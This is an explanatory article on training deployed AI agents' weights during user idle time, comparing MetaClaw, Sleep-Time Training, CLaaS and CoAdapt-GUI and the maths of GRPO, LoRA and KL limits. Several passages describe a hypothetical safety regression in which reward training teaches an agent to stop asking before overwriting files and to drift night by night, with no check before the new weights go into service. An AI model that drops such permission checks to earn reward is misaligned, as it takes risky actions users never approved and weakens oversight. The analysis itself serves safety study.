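# Updating a deployed AI agent's weights while it is idle

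## How an agent can go on learning after release

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a shell, a calendar or a browser. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train an agent, release it and leave the weights alone until the next version, so an agent that makes a mistake in March will probably still make it in June. A few research systems go on training after release. They record how the agent did its tasks, use those records to adjust the weights while the user is away, and then put the changed model into service. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this opportunistic policy optimisation. Its scheduler checks for signs that the user has left.

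Training an agent after release is attractive because people's work changes, and a fixed model keeps failing at tasks its original training barely covered. But each round of training may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

A hypothetical personal assistant keeps a log of software releases, which another program reads. The program accepts times only in ISO 8601 format with a time zone, such as 2026-04-08T15:00:00+02:00. The assistant keeps writing "April 8, 3 pm", and the program rejects the entry. In simulated office work, Xia and colleagues found that agents repeatedly got time formats wrong, changed files without a backup, and ignored naming conventions.

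### A written note or a change to the weights

The quick way to fix an agent's mistake is to write a note, such as "Write times in ISO 8601 with a time-zone offset." The system stores the note and adds it to the model's prompt whenever a task involves dates. In MetaClaw, a second language model writes such notes, called skills, from the records of failed tasks. That takes seconds, and the note applies from the next task on. Anyone can read, edit or delete it.

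The slower fix is to train the model until it writes the right format without a reminder. This takes minutes to hours and needs many task records, and nobody can read the learned rule from the weights afterwards.

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, has one formula for both:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them (notes, skills, old records), e for the new experience, and U for the update procedure. Writing a note changes s, training changes θ, and MetaClaw changes both. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of frontier models and agent software, all with frozen weights, so those agents could learn only through text.

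When an agent stores what it learns as text, the model must reread that text at every query, and the system must find the right entry in a growing store. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on to the weights for each of eight simulated users, so that the model could answer questions about the user's history with nothing in its prompt. It answered 59.9% correctly, against 47.8% for a system that retrieved relevant notes. Preparing the training material took about 150 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). By their estimate, the add-on saves that many tokens after roughly 600 queries compared with putting the whole history in the prompt, but only after about 100,000 compared with retrieval. The estimate leaves out the computation used in training, so the add-on would need more queries than this to produce a net saving. Judged by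 computation alone, a detail such as one user's date format is better kept in a note, and Fang and colleagues think weights are best used for knowledge that thousands of users share.

Weights also did worse in two other ways. When asked about things the user had never mentioned, the model made up specific salaries and body weights, whereas a text system could search and find no entry. The model also forgot facts. When the team repeated its questions eighty sessions later, its accuracy had dropped to 32.4%, while accuracy with retrieval had dropped only to 40.1%. However, the model's habit of declining unanswerable questions held steady throughout. A date format is more like a habit than a fact, which gives some reason to expect it to last. But Fang and colleagues trained their model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the notes, whereas MetaClaw uses reward-based training.

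Training also takes machine time. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) updated a fairly small model (4 billion weights) after each simulated day. Each update took an average of 12.3 GPU-hours, or about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, plus calls to a larger outside model that corrected and scored the attempts.

Weight training can help when a note in the prompt is not enough. In one of MetaClaw's cases, the agent had to append a release record with four required fields. The prompt included a note about the ISO 8601 date format, but the agent left out one of the other fields and got no credit from the checker. After weight training, it produced all four. Xia and colleagues picked this single case as an illustration, but the pattern is plausible, since doing a fiddly task reliably takes more than knowing the rule a note supplies.

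### What training needs

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text in its context, and the agent acts on the tokens sampled from those probabilities. That text includes any notes, so a note changes the policy even though the weights stay the same.

The agent trains on trajectories, each the full record of one attempt. Liu and colleagues write a trajectory as the request, then alternating actions and results, then the reply to the user. Training also needs a reward, a number for how well the attempt went. For the release log, a checker can give 1 if the other program accepts the entry and 0 if it does not. Many tasks have no such checker, so a second model scores the attempt instead. MetaClaw uses a process reward model, which scores the separate steps of a trajectory.

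Retraining every weight of a large model for one user would be very expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual shortcut, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices, called an adapter, alongside them. Suppose one layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds nearly 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds to it the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original number. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold and the memory needed for training threefold, without slowing the model's answers.

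According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, the documentation for a training service, LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning, even when the matrices it adds are very narrow. If an adapter can improve behaviour as much as full retraining can, its small size does not guarantee that it will change behaviour only a little.

### Learning from scored attempts

Policy-gradient training works by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the trainer shifts the weights so that the actions in good attempts become more probable and those in bad attempts less so. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard formula:

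$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The request is x, the attempt is y, R(y) is its reward, and π is the probability of that attempt under the current weights. The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise the average reward. The logarithm term on the right is the direction that makes this attempt more probable, and the trainer moves the weights along it in proportion to R(y) − b. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the attempt, because subtracting it then leaves the average direction unchanged. A good choice of b makes the estimate less noisy.

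In this kind of training, the model has to produce a correct date itself and get the reward for it, because nobody shows it one.

The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict it, typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both MetaClaw and Sleep-Time Training use. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and takes the group's mean reward, μ, as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, to get what the field calls the advantage of attempt i:

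$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the assistant writes the log entry four times and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of the two accepted entries and lowers that of the two rejected ones. If the rewards were 1, 0, 0, 0 instead, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would get an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

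When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If both accepted entries also happened to skip a backup, training makes skipping the backup more likely too. Over many groups, such coincidences average out unless skipping the backup helps earn the reward.

If all four entries fail, the mean is 0 and each reward equals it, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four succeed. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant, discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts will all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. An assistant that gets the format right half the time wastes one in eight groups of four, and one that gets it right one time in twenty wastes about 81% of them. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and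 Yearick put the share of wasted groups at 44% with eight attempts per problem.

This is an obstacle for an agent in use, because the tasks that most need correcting are the ones it nearly always fails. A note can help by producing the first few successes. Liu and colleagues go further by having an outside model replace the earliest faulty step of a failed attempt, after which the agent carries on from there. Their method also needs several attempts at each task from the same starting point, which they get by resetting simulated services. An agent in use can't get repeated attempts this way, because a real user asks only once and a sent email can't be taken back.

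GRPO takes one more device from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each token, the trainer computes the ratio r of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. It then maximises

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the range. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step. With ε at 0.2, a token from an accepted entry earns no further credit once its probability has grown by a fifth, and a token from a rejected entry none once its probability has shrunk by a fifth. This takes away the incentive to go further, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it is neither a hard limit nor a safety guarantee. The original GRPO also penalises distance from a reference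 copy of the model. The objective in Sleep-Time Training has clipping and no such penalty.

### Old records, forgetting and safety regression

Data are on-policy when the current weights produced them, and off-policy when older weights or some other source did. Training in idle time tends to use off-policy data, since records accumulate for hours or days before training. Reweighting old attempts by the probability ratio corrects part of the mismatch.

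Adding a note can make earlier training records out of date. Suppose the assistant gets a date wrong on Monday, the system adds the ISO 8601 note on Tuesday, and training runs on Thursday. Training on Monday's record would penalize the model for an error the note has already fixed, so MetaClaw discards such records. Liu and colleagues deliberately accept off-policy data, because their repaired attempts contain steps that another model wrote. The effect of using off-policy data depends on the method. In Fang and colleagues' work, training on the model's own answers reached the 59.9% above, while ordinary supervised training on the same material reached 36.9%.

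Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Researchers described it in neural networks in 1989. The same weights serve many tasks, so adjusting them for one task can worsen performance on another. For example, after weeks of training on log entries, the assistant might draft worse letters.

A safety regression is a fall in safe behaviour after an update. The agent might refuse fewer harmful requests, or stop asking before it does something risky. This could happen unintentionally. Suppose the agent normally asks before it overwrites a file. During overnight training no user is there to answer, so attempts that stop to ask never finish and score 0, while those that overwrite the file straight away score 1. GRPO then trains the agent not to ask. The log entries would keep improving and re-running old log tasks would not reveal the problem, so catching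 it requires a test that checks whether the agent still asks.

### Idle time without training

The similarly named *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a different technique, which uses idle time to prepare text. Before the user asks anything, the model reads the available material, such as a code base or documents, works out what the user may want to know, and writes a new version that includes those inferences. It then has less to work out when it uses this version to answer a question. On two sets of adapted mathematics problems, this cut the computation needed at question time about fivefold for the same accuracy. With ten questions about the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computation while the user waits costs ten times as much as computation in idle time. Letta (2025) sells agents that work this way.

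An agent that updates its notes rather than its weights might spend the night rewriting its calendar summary for the release log, with every time in ISO 8601. Its weights don't change, so deleting the summary undoes the whole effect. The agent can't forget anything through training, though a bad summary can mislead it.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) study a model that has a "sleep" phase before it clears its short-term memory. In this phase, the model turns recent text into "fast weights", a set of numbers it carries forward. This is a borderline case of updating weights, because the numbers change to retain what the model has just read, whereas the updates in MetaClaw reinforce actions that scored well.

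### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies test idle-time updating directly. Papers on working systems describe how those systems are built, and their simulated deployments come closest to the real setting, but Xia and colleagues wrote their own benchmark tasks and Liu and colleagues followed one synthetic user for four days. Controlled experiments on forgetting and safety isolate the training step, usually with no idle window and no returning user. Theoretical results can bound how far one update moves a policy, but a live agent may not meet their assumptions. Live services have real users and real consequences, but in most recorded cases a company updated the model for everyone at once, so the evidence applies less closely to an assistant that retrains overnight for one person.

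## How published systems trigger, run and install an update

MetaClaw is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent software and the service that runs the model. Because every request goes through it, MetaClaw can add skills to the prompt, record what the agent does, and choose which adapter the model uses. A cloud service does the training, so the user doesn't need a GPU.

Xia and colleagues describe a loop that runs once for each task:

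1. MetaClaw compares the new task with its stored skills and adds the closest matches to the prompt.
2. The agent does the task, and the process reward model scores the trajectory.
3. MetaClaw stamps the trajectory with the version number of the current skill library.
4. A failed attempt goes to the skill writer. Any other attempt goes into the training buffer.
5. Once enough failures have built up, the skill writer adds new skills. The version number goes up by one, and MetaClaw deletes every trajectory with an older number from the buffer.
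6. If the user is away and the buffer holds at least one full batch, the cloud service trains the adapter with GRPO.
7. MetaClaw swaps the new adapter into the running service.

Step 6 sets a minimum because an update based on a handful of attempts is noisy and can make the agent worse. Xia and colleagues expect training to lag behind skill writing by days or longer. Step 7 follows step 6 with no test of the new adapter in between.

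### When the user counts as away

A background scheduler uses three signals to detect when the user is away. It counts all of the user's chosen sleeping hours as free. It also reads the operating system's timer for keyboard and mouse input, and opens a training window after 30 minutes without input, or another interval the user sets. Finally, it checks the user's Google Calendar and counts scheduled meetings as time when the user isn't using the agent.

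Here is how an ordinary working day might look:

| Time | What the user is doing | Sign of absence | Time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00–07:00 | Sleeping | Set sleeping hours | 8 h |
| 10:00–10:50 | Attending a meeting | Calendar | 50 min |
| 12:30–13:30 | Having lunch | No input for 30 minutes, from 13:00 | 30 min |
| | | **Total** | **9 h 20 min** |

Lunch yields only half an hour, because the scheduler spends the first half waiting. The night supplies 86% of the total.

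If the user comes back before an update finishes, the trainer saves a checkpoint partway through the batch and continues from there in the next window. An update as long as Sleep-Time Training's for its smallest model, about 92 minutes, could start at 10:00, run through the meeting and lunch windows, and finish at 23:12 that night. If it waited for the night to start, it would finish at 00:32. The user is asleep at both times, so using the daytime windows would make no difference to them. Daytime windows help only with short updates. A 20-minute update, for example, would be ready before the meeting ended.

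The rule for opening and closing windows doesn't resolve conflicting signals. A window opens when any signal indicates absence and closes when any signal indicates return. If the user types at 23:30, the sleeping hours indicate absence but the keyboard indicates return. The same conflict arises when someone takes notes on a laptop during a meeting. Xia and colleagues don't say which signal should take precedence. Return presumably should, since the aim is to avoid interrupting people, and they do write that the trainer pauses when input resumes. But the scheduler would then also need a rule for reopening the window, because the sleeping hours still indicate absence a second after the last keystroke. If the user typed until 23:45 and the scheduler then waited its usual 30 minutes, training would resume at 00:15 and the day's total would fall to 8 hours 35 minutes.

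The keyboard timer can also miss a user who is active. MetaClaw targets platforms such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent available through more than 20 messaging channels. If someone messages the agent from a phone at lunch, the computer's keyboard stays idle, so the scheduler opens an update window in the middle of the conversation. MetaClaw could avoid this by checking when the last request arrived, since it is a proxy and receives every request, but its three signals don't include this check.

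The agent may be busy even when the user is away. People give agents long jobs so that they can do something else, and OpenClaw also wakes its agent at intervals to check for things that need attention. If the swap comes in the middle of a job, the agent takes its first actions with the old weights and the rest with the new ones. The job's trajectory then mixes two policies, and reweighting old attempts during training requires knowing which policy produced each step. One fix would be to let running jobs finish on the old adapter and send only new jobs to the new one. Xia and colleagues don't describe such a step, though they acknowledge that idle detection depends on how each user configures it.

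According to the release notes in the project's code repository (MetaClaw, 2026), the software gained idle-time scheduling in version 0.3, on 13 March 2026, four days after its first public release. The version of 11 March had already made weight training optional. Unlike the system described in the paper, the software lets users switch the scheduler off. The default mode combines skills with training in idle windows, but another mode trains as soon as a batch is full, whether or not anyone is using the agent.

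### Which records to keep

MetaClaw's paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of its rule for discarding outdated trajectories. In one passage, the buffer collects trajectories from several versions of the skill library, and the training formula averages over all of them. In another, the system deletes all older trajectories whenever a new version appears. Under this deletion rule, every trajectory in the buffer has the current version number, so the formula has only one version to average over.

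Each new skill empties the buffer, which greatly affects how often training can happen. Suppose that training needs 32 successful attempts and that six failures trigger a new skill. (Xia and colleagues don't state their own numbers, though their skill writer's prompt shows up to six failures at a time.) If the agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, the chance that it collects 32 successes before its sixth failure is about 22%. If it succeeds at half of them, the chance is about four in a million, so the agents that most need training would rarely get it.

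The problem gets worse if a single failure triggers a new skill, as Xia and colleagues describe in their experiments. The agent would then need 32 successes in a row. At a success rate of 80%, a fresh run of 32 tasks would achieve this less than once in a thousand tries. There is also no option to skip writing a skill, because the skill writer's prompt asks for at least one new skill each time. Yet Xia and colleagues trained a model that failed most of its tasks, so they presumably used a smaller batch, a looser definition of failure, or a buffer that spanned several versions.

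*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", keeps old records and limits their age instead. It trains an adapter on one GPU while another GPU runs the agent. Training starts once the buffer holds 32 examples, each one turn of a conversation. The buffer holds at most 512 examples and drops the oldest first when it overflows. CLaaS also deletes any example that has been in the buffer for more than 25 or 50 updates, depending on the training method.

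Each update draws 32 examples at random. An example takes part in all 25 updates before it expires if the buffer is nearly empty, but in only one or two if the buffer is full. This reuse helps when data are scarce, but too much of it can make training collapse. With REINFORCE++, one of three methods that Fallah and colleagues tried, results improved as they raised the age limit from 1 update to 25, but training collapsed at 50 because the examples came from a policy too different from the current one. Another method, SDPO, still benefited at 50. A safe age limit therefore depends on the training method, and Fallah and colleagues found theirs by trial and error.

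With an age limit counted in updates, overnight training would soon run out of examples, because no new ones arrive while the user sleeps to replace the old ones. About 25 updates would use up the whole buffer, and training would stop. At the 5 to 10 seconds per update that Fallah and colleagues report for a model with 8 billion weights, this would take two to four minutes of an eight-hour window.

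*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts an agent to phone apps it has never used, has the strictest rule. It keeps the policy fixed while the agent fills the buffer with attempts, makes at most one update, and then empties the buffer, even if the attempts were no use for training. Each attempt can train only the policy that produced it, which avoids stale data but limits each attempt to a single use.

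CoAdapt-GUI also rewrites its notes as it runs, so, like MetaClaw, it has to handle attempts made under different notes. It compares only attempts that share both the task and the notes, so differences in the notes don't skew the comparison, and the system doesn't have to discard earlier attempts when the notes change. MetaClaw could do the same, since its version stamps already record which skill library was in use, but it would need several attempts at the same task under each version.

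### Getting several attempts at one task

GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task, but MetaClaw's loop records only one. Xia and colleagues don't explain where the rest of the group comes from.

If MetaClaw groups different tasks together, it will treat a high score on an easy task as evidence of a good attempt. Suppose the reward model gives 0.95 to a simple calendar lookup and 0.75 to a difficult log entry that the agent handled well. The group's average is 0.85, so training would reinforce the lookup and discourage the actions that produced the log entry.

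The loop also sends failures to the skill writer, which leaves only the better attempts in the buffer. If the reward were 1 or 0, every attempt there would score 1 and GRPO would learn nothing. The process reward model gives finer scores, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group, which magnifies small differences. Four attempts with scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.90 get advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, as if two had failed and two had succeeded. A difference of 0.02 may be just noise in the reward model. Guo and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the spread, so the same scores would give advantages of only ±0.01 in their system.

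Liu and colleagues' Sleep-Time Training gets its groups of attempts by having the agent repeat tasks from the day. Each night begins with 20 of that day's tasks, and the agent attempts each one four times in simulated services that the system resets before every attempt. The system keeps the first two attempts at each task, whatever their quality, and an outside model, GPT-5.6-Luna, corrects each one. The outside model can change the agent's actions but can't invent their results, because the system runs the corrected actions in a fresh copy of the services and records the results. If something goes wrong, the outside model revises its version, up to 16 times. The agent then learns to imitate the versions that pass.

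The system then runs four rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent attempts every task twice more, and the outside model repairs the first faulty step in each attempt. If the assistant read the release notes correctly but wrote the log entry without a time zone, the system would replay the reading step, substitute a correct entry, and let the assistant finish. The system groups the original attempt with the repaired one, so even a task that the agent always fails can provide both a failure and a success to compare. A separate call to the outside model scores each attempt 1 or 0, without information about which attempts were repaired.

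Before any repairs, this makes 240 attempts a night for 20 tasks, so the agent learns mostly from re-enactments. For a real user, the system would need a copy of that person's mailbox, calendar and files as they stood when the task began, and a working imitation of every tool. Liu and colleagues had to simulate 80 tools on 33 servers for one fictional user.

Guo and colleagues also depend on resets. Their agent makes four attempts at each task in an emulated phone, because exploring an unfamiliar app on a real one might expose private data or do something irreversible. In one run with the Chrome browser, every attempt scored zero for the first 11 rounds, so weight training had nothing to learn from until the agent's notes improved. In round 12, the agent averaged 0.25 over four attempts with revised notes but still scored zero with the original ones. The revised notes included instructions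 to deal with first-launch screens and to change approach when an action had no effect.

Many groups are wasted even when resets are available. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) had an agent attempt each of 100 simulated household tasks eight times. In 39 of the 100 groups, all eight attempts ended with the same reward. The researchers could often spot such a group after ten steps, because its attempts had barely diverged. Stopping those groups at that point made training 10.7% faster. The same check could help an overnight system fit its training into a short window, although it sometimes discards a useful group. In their initial analysis, four of the 21 groups it flagged would have ended with mixed results.

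CLaaS doesn't use repeated attempts at the same task. Fallah and colleagues therefore rule out GRPO, which needs them, and use three methods that can learn from a single attempt. REINFORCE++ compares each attempt with the whole batch instead of with other attempts at the same task. PPO takes its baseline from a second model, so it needs no group of attempts. SDPO uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives feedback on the attempt, such as "the time zone is missing", and the trainer moves the agent's token probabilities towards those the teacher produces given that feedback.

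For a personal assistant, this looks like the most practical approach because it needs no copy of the user's accounts, but it still needs a reliable score. Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on conversations in which an attacker tries to make the model break its rules, and each conversation came with a program that checked the replies. Few requests to an assistant have such a checker. OpenClaw-RL, another system that trains during use, takes its signals from user replies and test results, according to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*.

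### How much one round of training can change

A long training window can include only a few weight updates. Sleep-Time Training makes seven on the first night, three by imitation and four by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cut the imitation steps to two on the second night and one on the third so that later training would not overwrite earlier habits. The rest of the hour and a half is spent mainly on attempts and repairs. Zhai and Wang similarly spent about 95% of their training time generating attempts.

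Small technical choices also affect the size of an update. If every group in a round has uniform rewards, Liu and colleagues skip the update. Otherwise weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, would change the model even though there was nothing to learn. Zhai and Wang noticed that attempts with zero advantage dilute the update, because the trainer still counts them when it averages over a batch. When they stopped the unpromising groups and left them out of the batch, the average gradient became 16% larger at the same learning rate. An operator who filters out useless data to save time would therefore also make each update larger, perhaps without realising it.

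The systems differ most in what they measure change against. Sleep-Time Training uses clipping, which compares the new policy with the one that produced the latest attempts. That reference point changes as the agent does, so small permitted changes can add up over many nights. CoAdapt-GUI penalises distance from its starting adapter, which stays fixed as a reference across updates. In its main experiment, it also stops after 20 rounds per app, which allows at most 20 updates. MetaClaw is meant to run indefinitely, and Xia and colleagues describe neither a cap on steps nor a penalty for drifting from the original model.

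| System | What starts training | What it trains on | What limits the change | How the new weights go into service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaClaw | User away, and a full batch in the buffer | Successful attempts made with the current skills | No stated cap or penalty | Hot swap straight after training |
| Sleep-Time Training | End of each day | That day's tasks, repeated and repaired in simulated services | Five to seven steps a night; clipping | The night's final weights start the next day |
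| CLaaS | 32 examples in the buffer, at any hour | Up to 512 recent examples, with an age limit of 25 or 50 updates | Age limit; clipping; a small penalty for drift in two of the three methods | Adapter reloads while the agent is in use |
| CoAdapt-GUI | At least three usable attempts in the buffer | Attempts by the current adapter only, each used once | One step per buffer; penalty for distance from the starting adapter | Training ends, and the adapter stays fixed during use |

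None of the four systems requires new weights to pass a check before they go into service. Guo and colleagues check revised notes for formatting errors and app-specific details, and they compare sets of notes by how well the agent does with them, but they do no equivalent check on the adapter and keep the last one. Liu and colleagues likewise start each day with the final weights from the night before and don't choose among the versions saved during training.

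### What waiting for idle time gains

Xia and colleagues train in idle time because a hot swap briefly interrupts the agent. In Zhai and Wang's system, the swap took about one second. They saved an adapter to disk and loaded it into the running model after every round of training. A full round took almost five minutes, so the swap accounted for about 0.3% of the time.

The swap is quick because adapters are small. Zhai and Wang's model has about 7.6 billion weights and takes up about 15 gigabytes. Their adapter, which uses matrices of width 16, has about 40 million weights and takes up 80 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Their setup had no users and ran on their own machines, and a larger model behind a cloud service may need longer. MetaClaw's experiments used Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. But even a swap that took a minute would fit between two requests. A system that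 trains in the cloud could train at any hour and would only have to wait for a quiet moment to install the result.

Idle-time training made more sense on phones than it does for MetaClaw. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz et al., 2019) describes how Google trained models, including ones for keyboard suggestions, on people's own devices. A phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it dropped out if any of these conditions ended. After training, the phone sent its changes to a server, which averaged them with changes from many other phones. The conditions protected the owner's battery, data allowance and use of the phone. MetaClaw trains on a cloud service, which affects none of these, so pausing the trainer whenever someone uses the keyboard protects very little.

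Waiting can save hardware, though. Liu and colleagues run training and the agent's practice attempts on the same eight GPUs. If those GPUs also served the user, training during the day would interfere with the agent's work, but training at night would use GPUs that were otherwise idle. CLaaS avoids the conflict by using a second GPU. Fallah and colleagues call the training "free" because it doesn't slow the agent down, but the second GPU still costs money.

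The saving shrinks when many users sleep at the same time. At about an hour and a half per update, one eight-GPU machine can serve only five users in an eight-hour night. With the largest model Liu and colleagues tried, which has 30 billion weights and takes about 2.6 hours to update, it can serve three. A provider whose customers all live in one time zone would need many machines at night and have little for them to do during the day. Spreading the training over 24 hours would triple the number of users per machine, but updates would no longer be limited to idle windows.

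A nightly schedule also gives the user the same model all day. If the assistant starts skipping backups on Wednesday morning, Tuesday night's update is the likely cause, and the operator can restore the previous weights. Faults are harder to trace in CLaaS. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a test conversation takes 30 to 60 seconds, so if the system loaded each step as soon as it finished, the weights could change several times within one conversation.

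Xia and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the timing of training matters, because they didn't compare training in idle time with training straight away. They compared an unchanged model, a model with skills, and a model with both skills and weight training.

The best use of idle time may be to test the new weights before anyone relies on them. An update that starts at 23:00 and takes about an hour and a half leaves more than six hours before the user wakes up. In that time, the system could repeat old tasks, check that the agent still asks before it overwrites a file, and keep the previous adapter if the new one does worse.

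## What theory says about limits on updates

An operator can limit an update during training or test the new weights before deploying them. Researchers have worked out what each method can guarantee, mostly in settings much simpler than a language model that works for one person.

### What each limit restrains

Clipping acts on the probability ratios of individual tokens in the recorded attempts. Tokens outside the batch have no ratio to clip, so if the night's records are all log entries, clipping does not limit changes in how the agent writes letters.

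A KL penalty compares whole policies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the reference rarely gives. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) give the usual objective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* as the average reward minus β times this divergence. A larger β penalises moving away from the reference more heavily.

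Suppose the released assistant asks before overwriting a file nine times in ten, and training makes it stop asking altogether. The divergence on those requests is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. But the penalty is averaged over all training requests, so if one in a thousand involves an overwrite, this change adds only 0.0023, which a modest gain in reward can outweigh.

An adapter's rank limits how many independent patterns in a layer's input it can respond to, but not how large a change it can make. A rank-16 adapter can respond to at most 16 patterns, and multiplying its entries by 1,000 leaves its rank the same. If the system merges each night's adapter into the model and starts a new one, the limit loosens because the ranks can add up. After 256 nights, rank-16 adapters could together produce any change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

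A maximum data age keeps the training records close to the current policy, but it doesn't limit how far that policy can drift. As old records expire, the system replaces them with records from the changed policy.

Only the last of these limits refers to old tasks directly. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, add this penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{t-1,i})^2$$

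F estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks, so changes to important weights are penalized heavily while unimportant ones can move freely. The system needs records of old tasks to estimate F. It measures each weight's movement from its value at the end of the previous stage, which in a nightly system is the previous night's update.

### Last night's policy or the released model

Suppose the released assistant overwrites files without asking 1% of the time, and each night's training multiplies that probability by 1.2, the ratio at which clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The probability reaches 6% after ten nights, 38% after twenty and 95% after twenty-five. Each night's change stays within the permitted ratio because the ratio is measured against the previous night's model, not the released one. A system that collects new attempts four times a night could make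 the same total change within a week.

A KL penalty can be anchored to either model, and the choice matters a great deal. Let p be the new probability of overwriting without asking, q the reference policy's probability, and Δ the extra reward for not asking. Training maximises

$$p\Delta-\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

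so training multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, and a probability of 1% becomes 6.9%. If the reference is always the released model, p stays at 6.9% however many nights the training continues. If the reference is last night's model, the odds grow by the same factor every night, and p passes 99% on the fifth. (This assumes that each night's training runs until it reaches the best trade-off.)

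The anchored penalty limits the policy's change only if β is large enough. At β = 0.1, the odds grow about 22,000-fold and p reaches 99.6%, even with the released model as the reference. A large β also limits changes the user wants. An assistant that writes ISO 8601 dates 1% of the time would also stop at 6.9%. A note in the prompt can help if the reference model also has it in its prompt. If the note alone raises the rate to 60%, training with the same penalty raises it to 92%.

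*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter limit, a cap on the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and a fixed safe policy's. With a cap of 3, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time in some situation can rise to at most 3% there, however rare the situation is. The divergence then can't exceed log 3, about 1.1. The user states how often the agent may break a constraint, and the method calculates the cap from records of the safe policy. It enforces the cap while the agent is in use by drawing replies and rejecting some, which takes extra computation.

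### Why a small step can do a lot of damage

A cap on distance treats all directions alike, but some directions hurt old tasks far more than others. Yu and colleagues derive this from a standard approximation. Let L be the average loss on old tasks, a number that falls as the agent does better, and let g be the gradient of the loss on tonight's tasks. Training moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. A Taylor expansion gives the change in old-task loss:

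$$L(\theta-\eta g)-L(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg+o(\eta^2)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the old-task loss curves in each direction. If the old tasks start at a minimum, the gradient ∇L is zero and the first term disappears. For a small step, the loss on old tasks then rises by about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

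In a model with two weights and H = diag(100, 0.01), a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1 give a step of length 0.1. A step of that length along the first weight raises the old-task loss by (0.01/2) × 100 = 0.5. Along the second weight, it raises the loss by (0.01/2) × 0.01 = 0.00005, 10,000 times less.

The weighted penalty uses this difference. Suppose tonight's tasks would gain equally from moving either weight by 1. (In the notation above, g = (1, 1), and the new tasks' own loss has curvature 1 in both directions.) Without a penalty, training moves both weights by 1 and the old-task loss rises by 50. With λ = 1 and F equal to the true curvature, training moves the first weight by 0.0099 and the second by 0.99, and the old-task loss rises by only 0.0098. The agent still gets almost all of the improvement available from the second weight, but almost none from the first.

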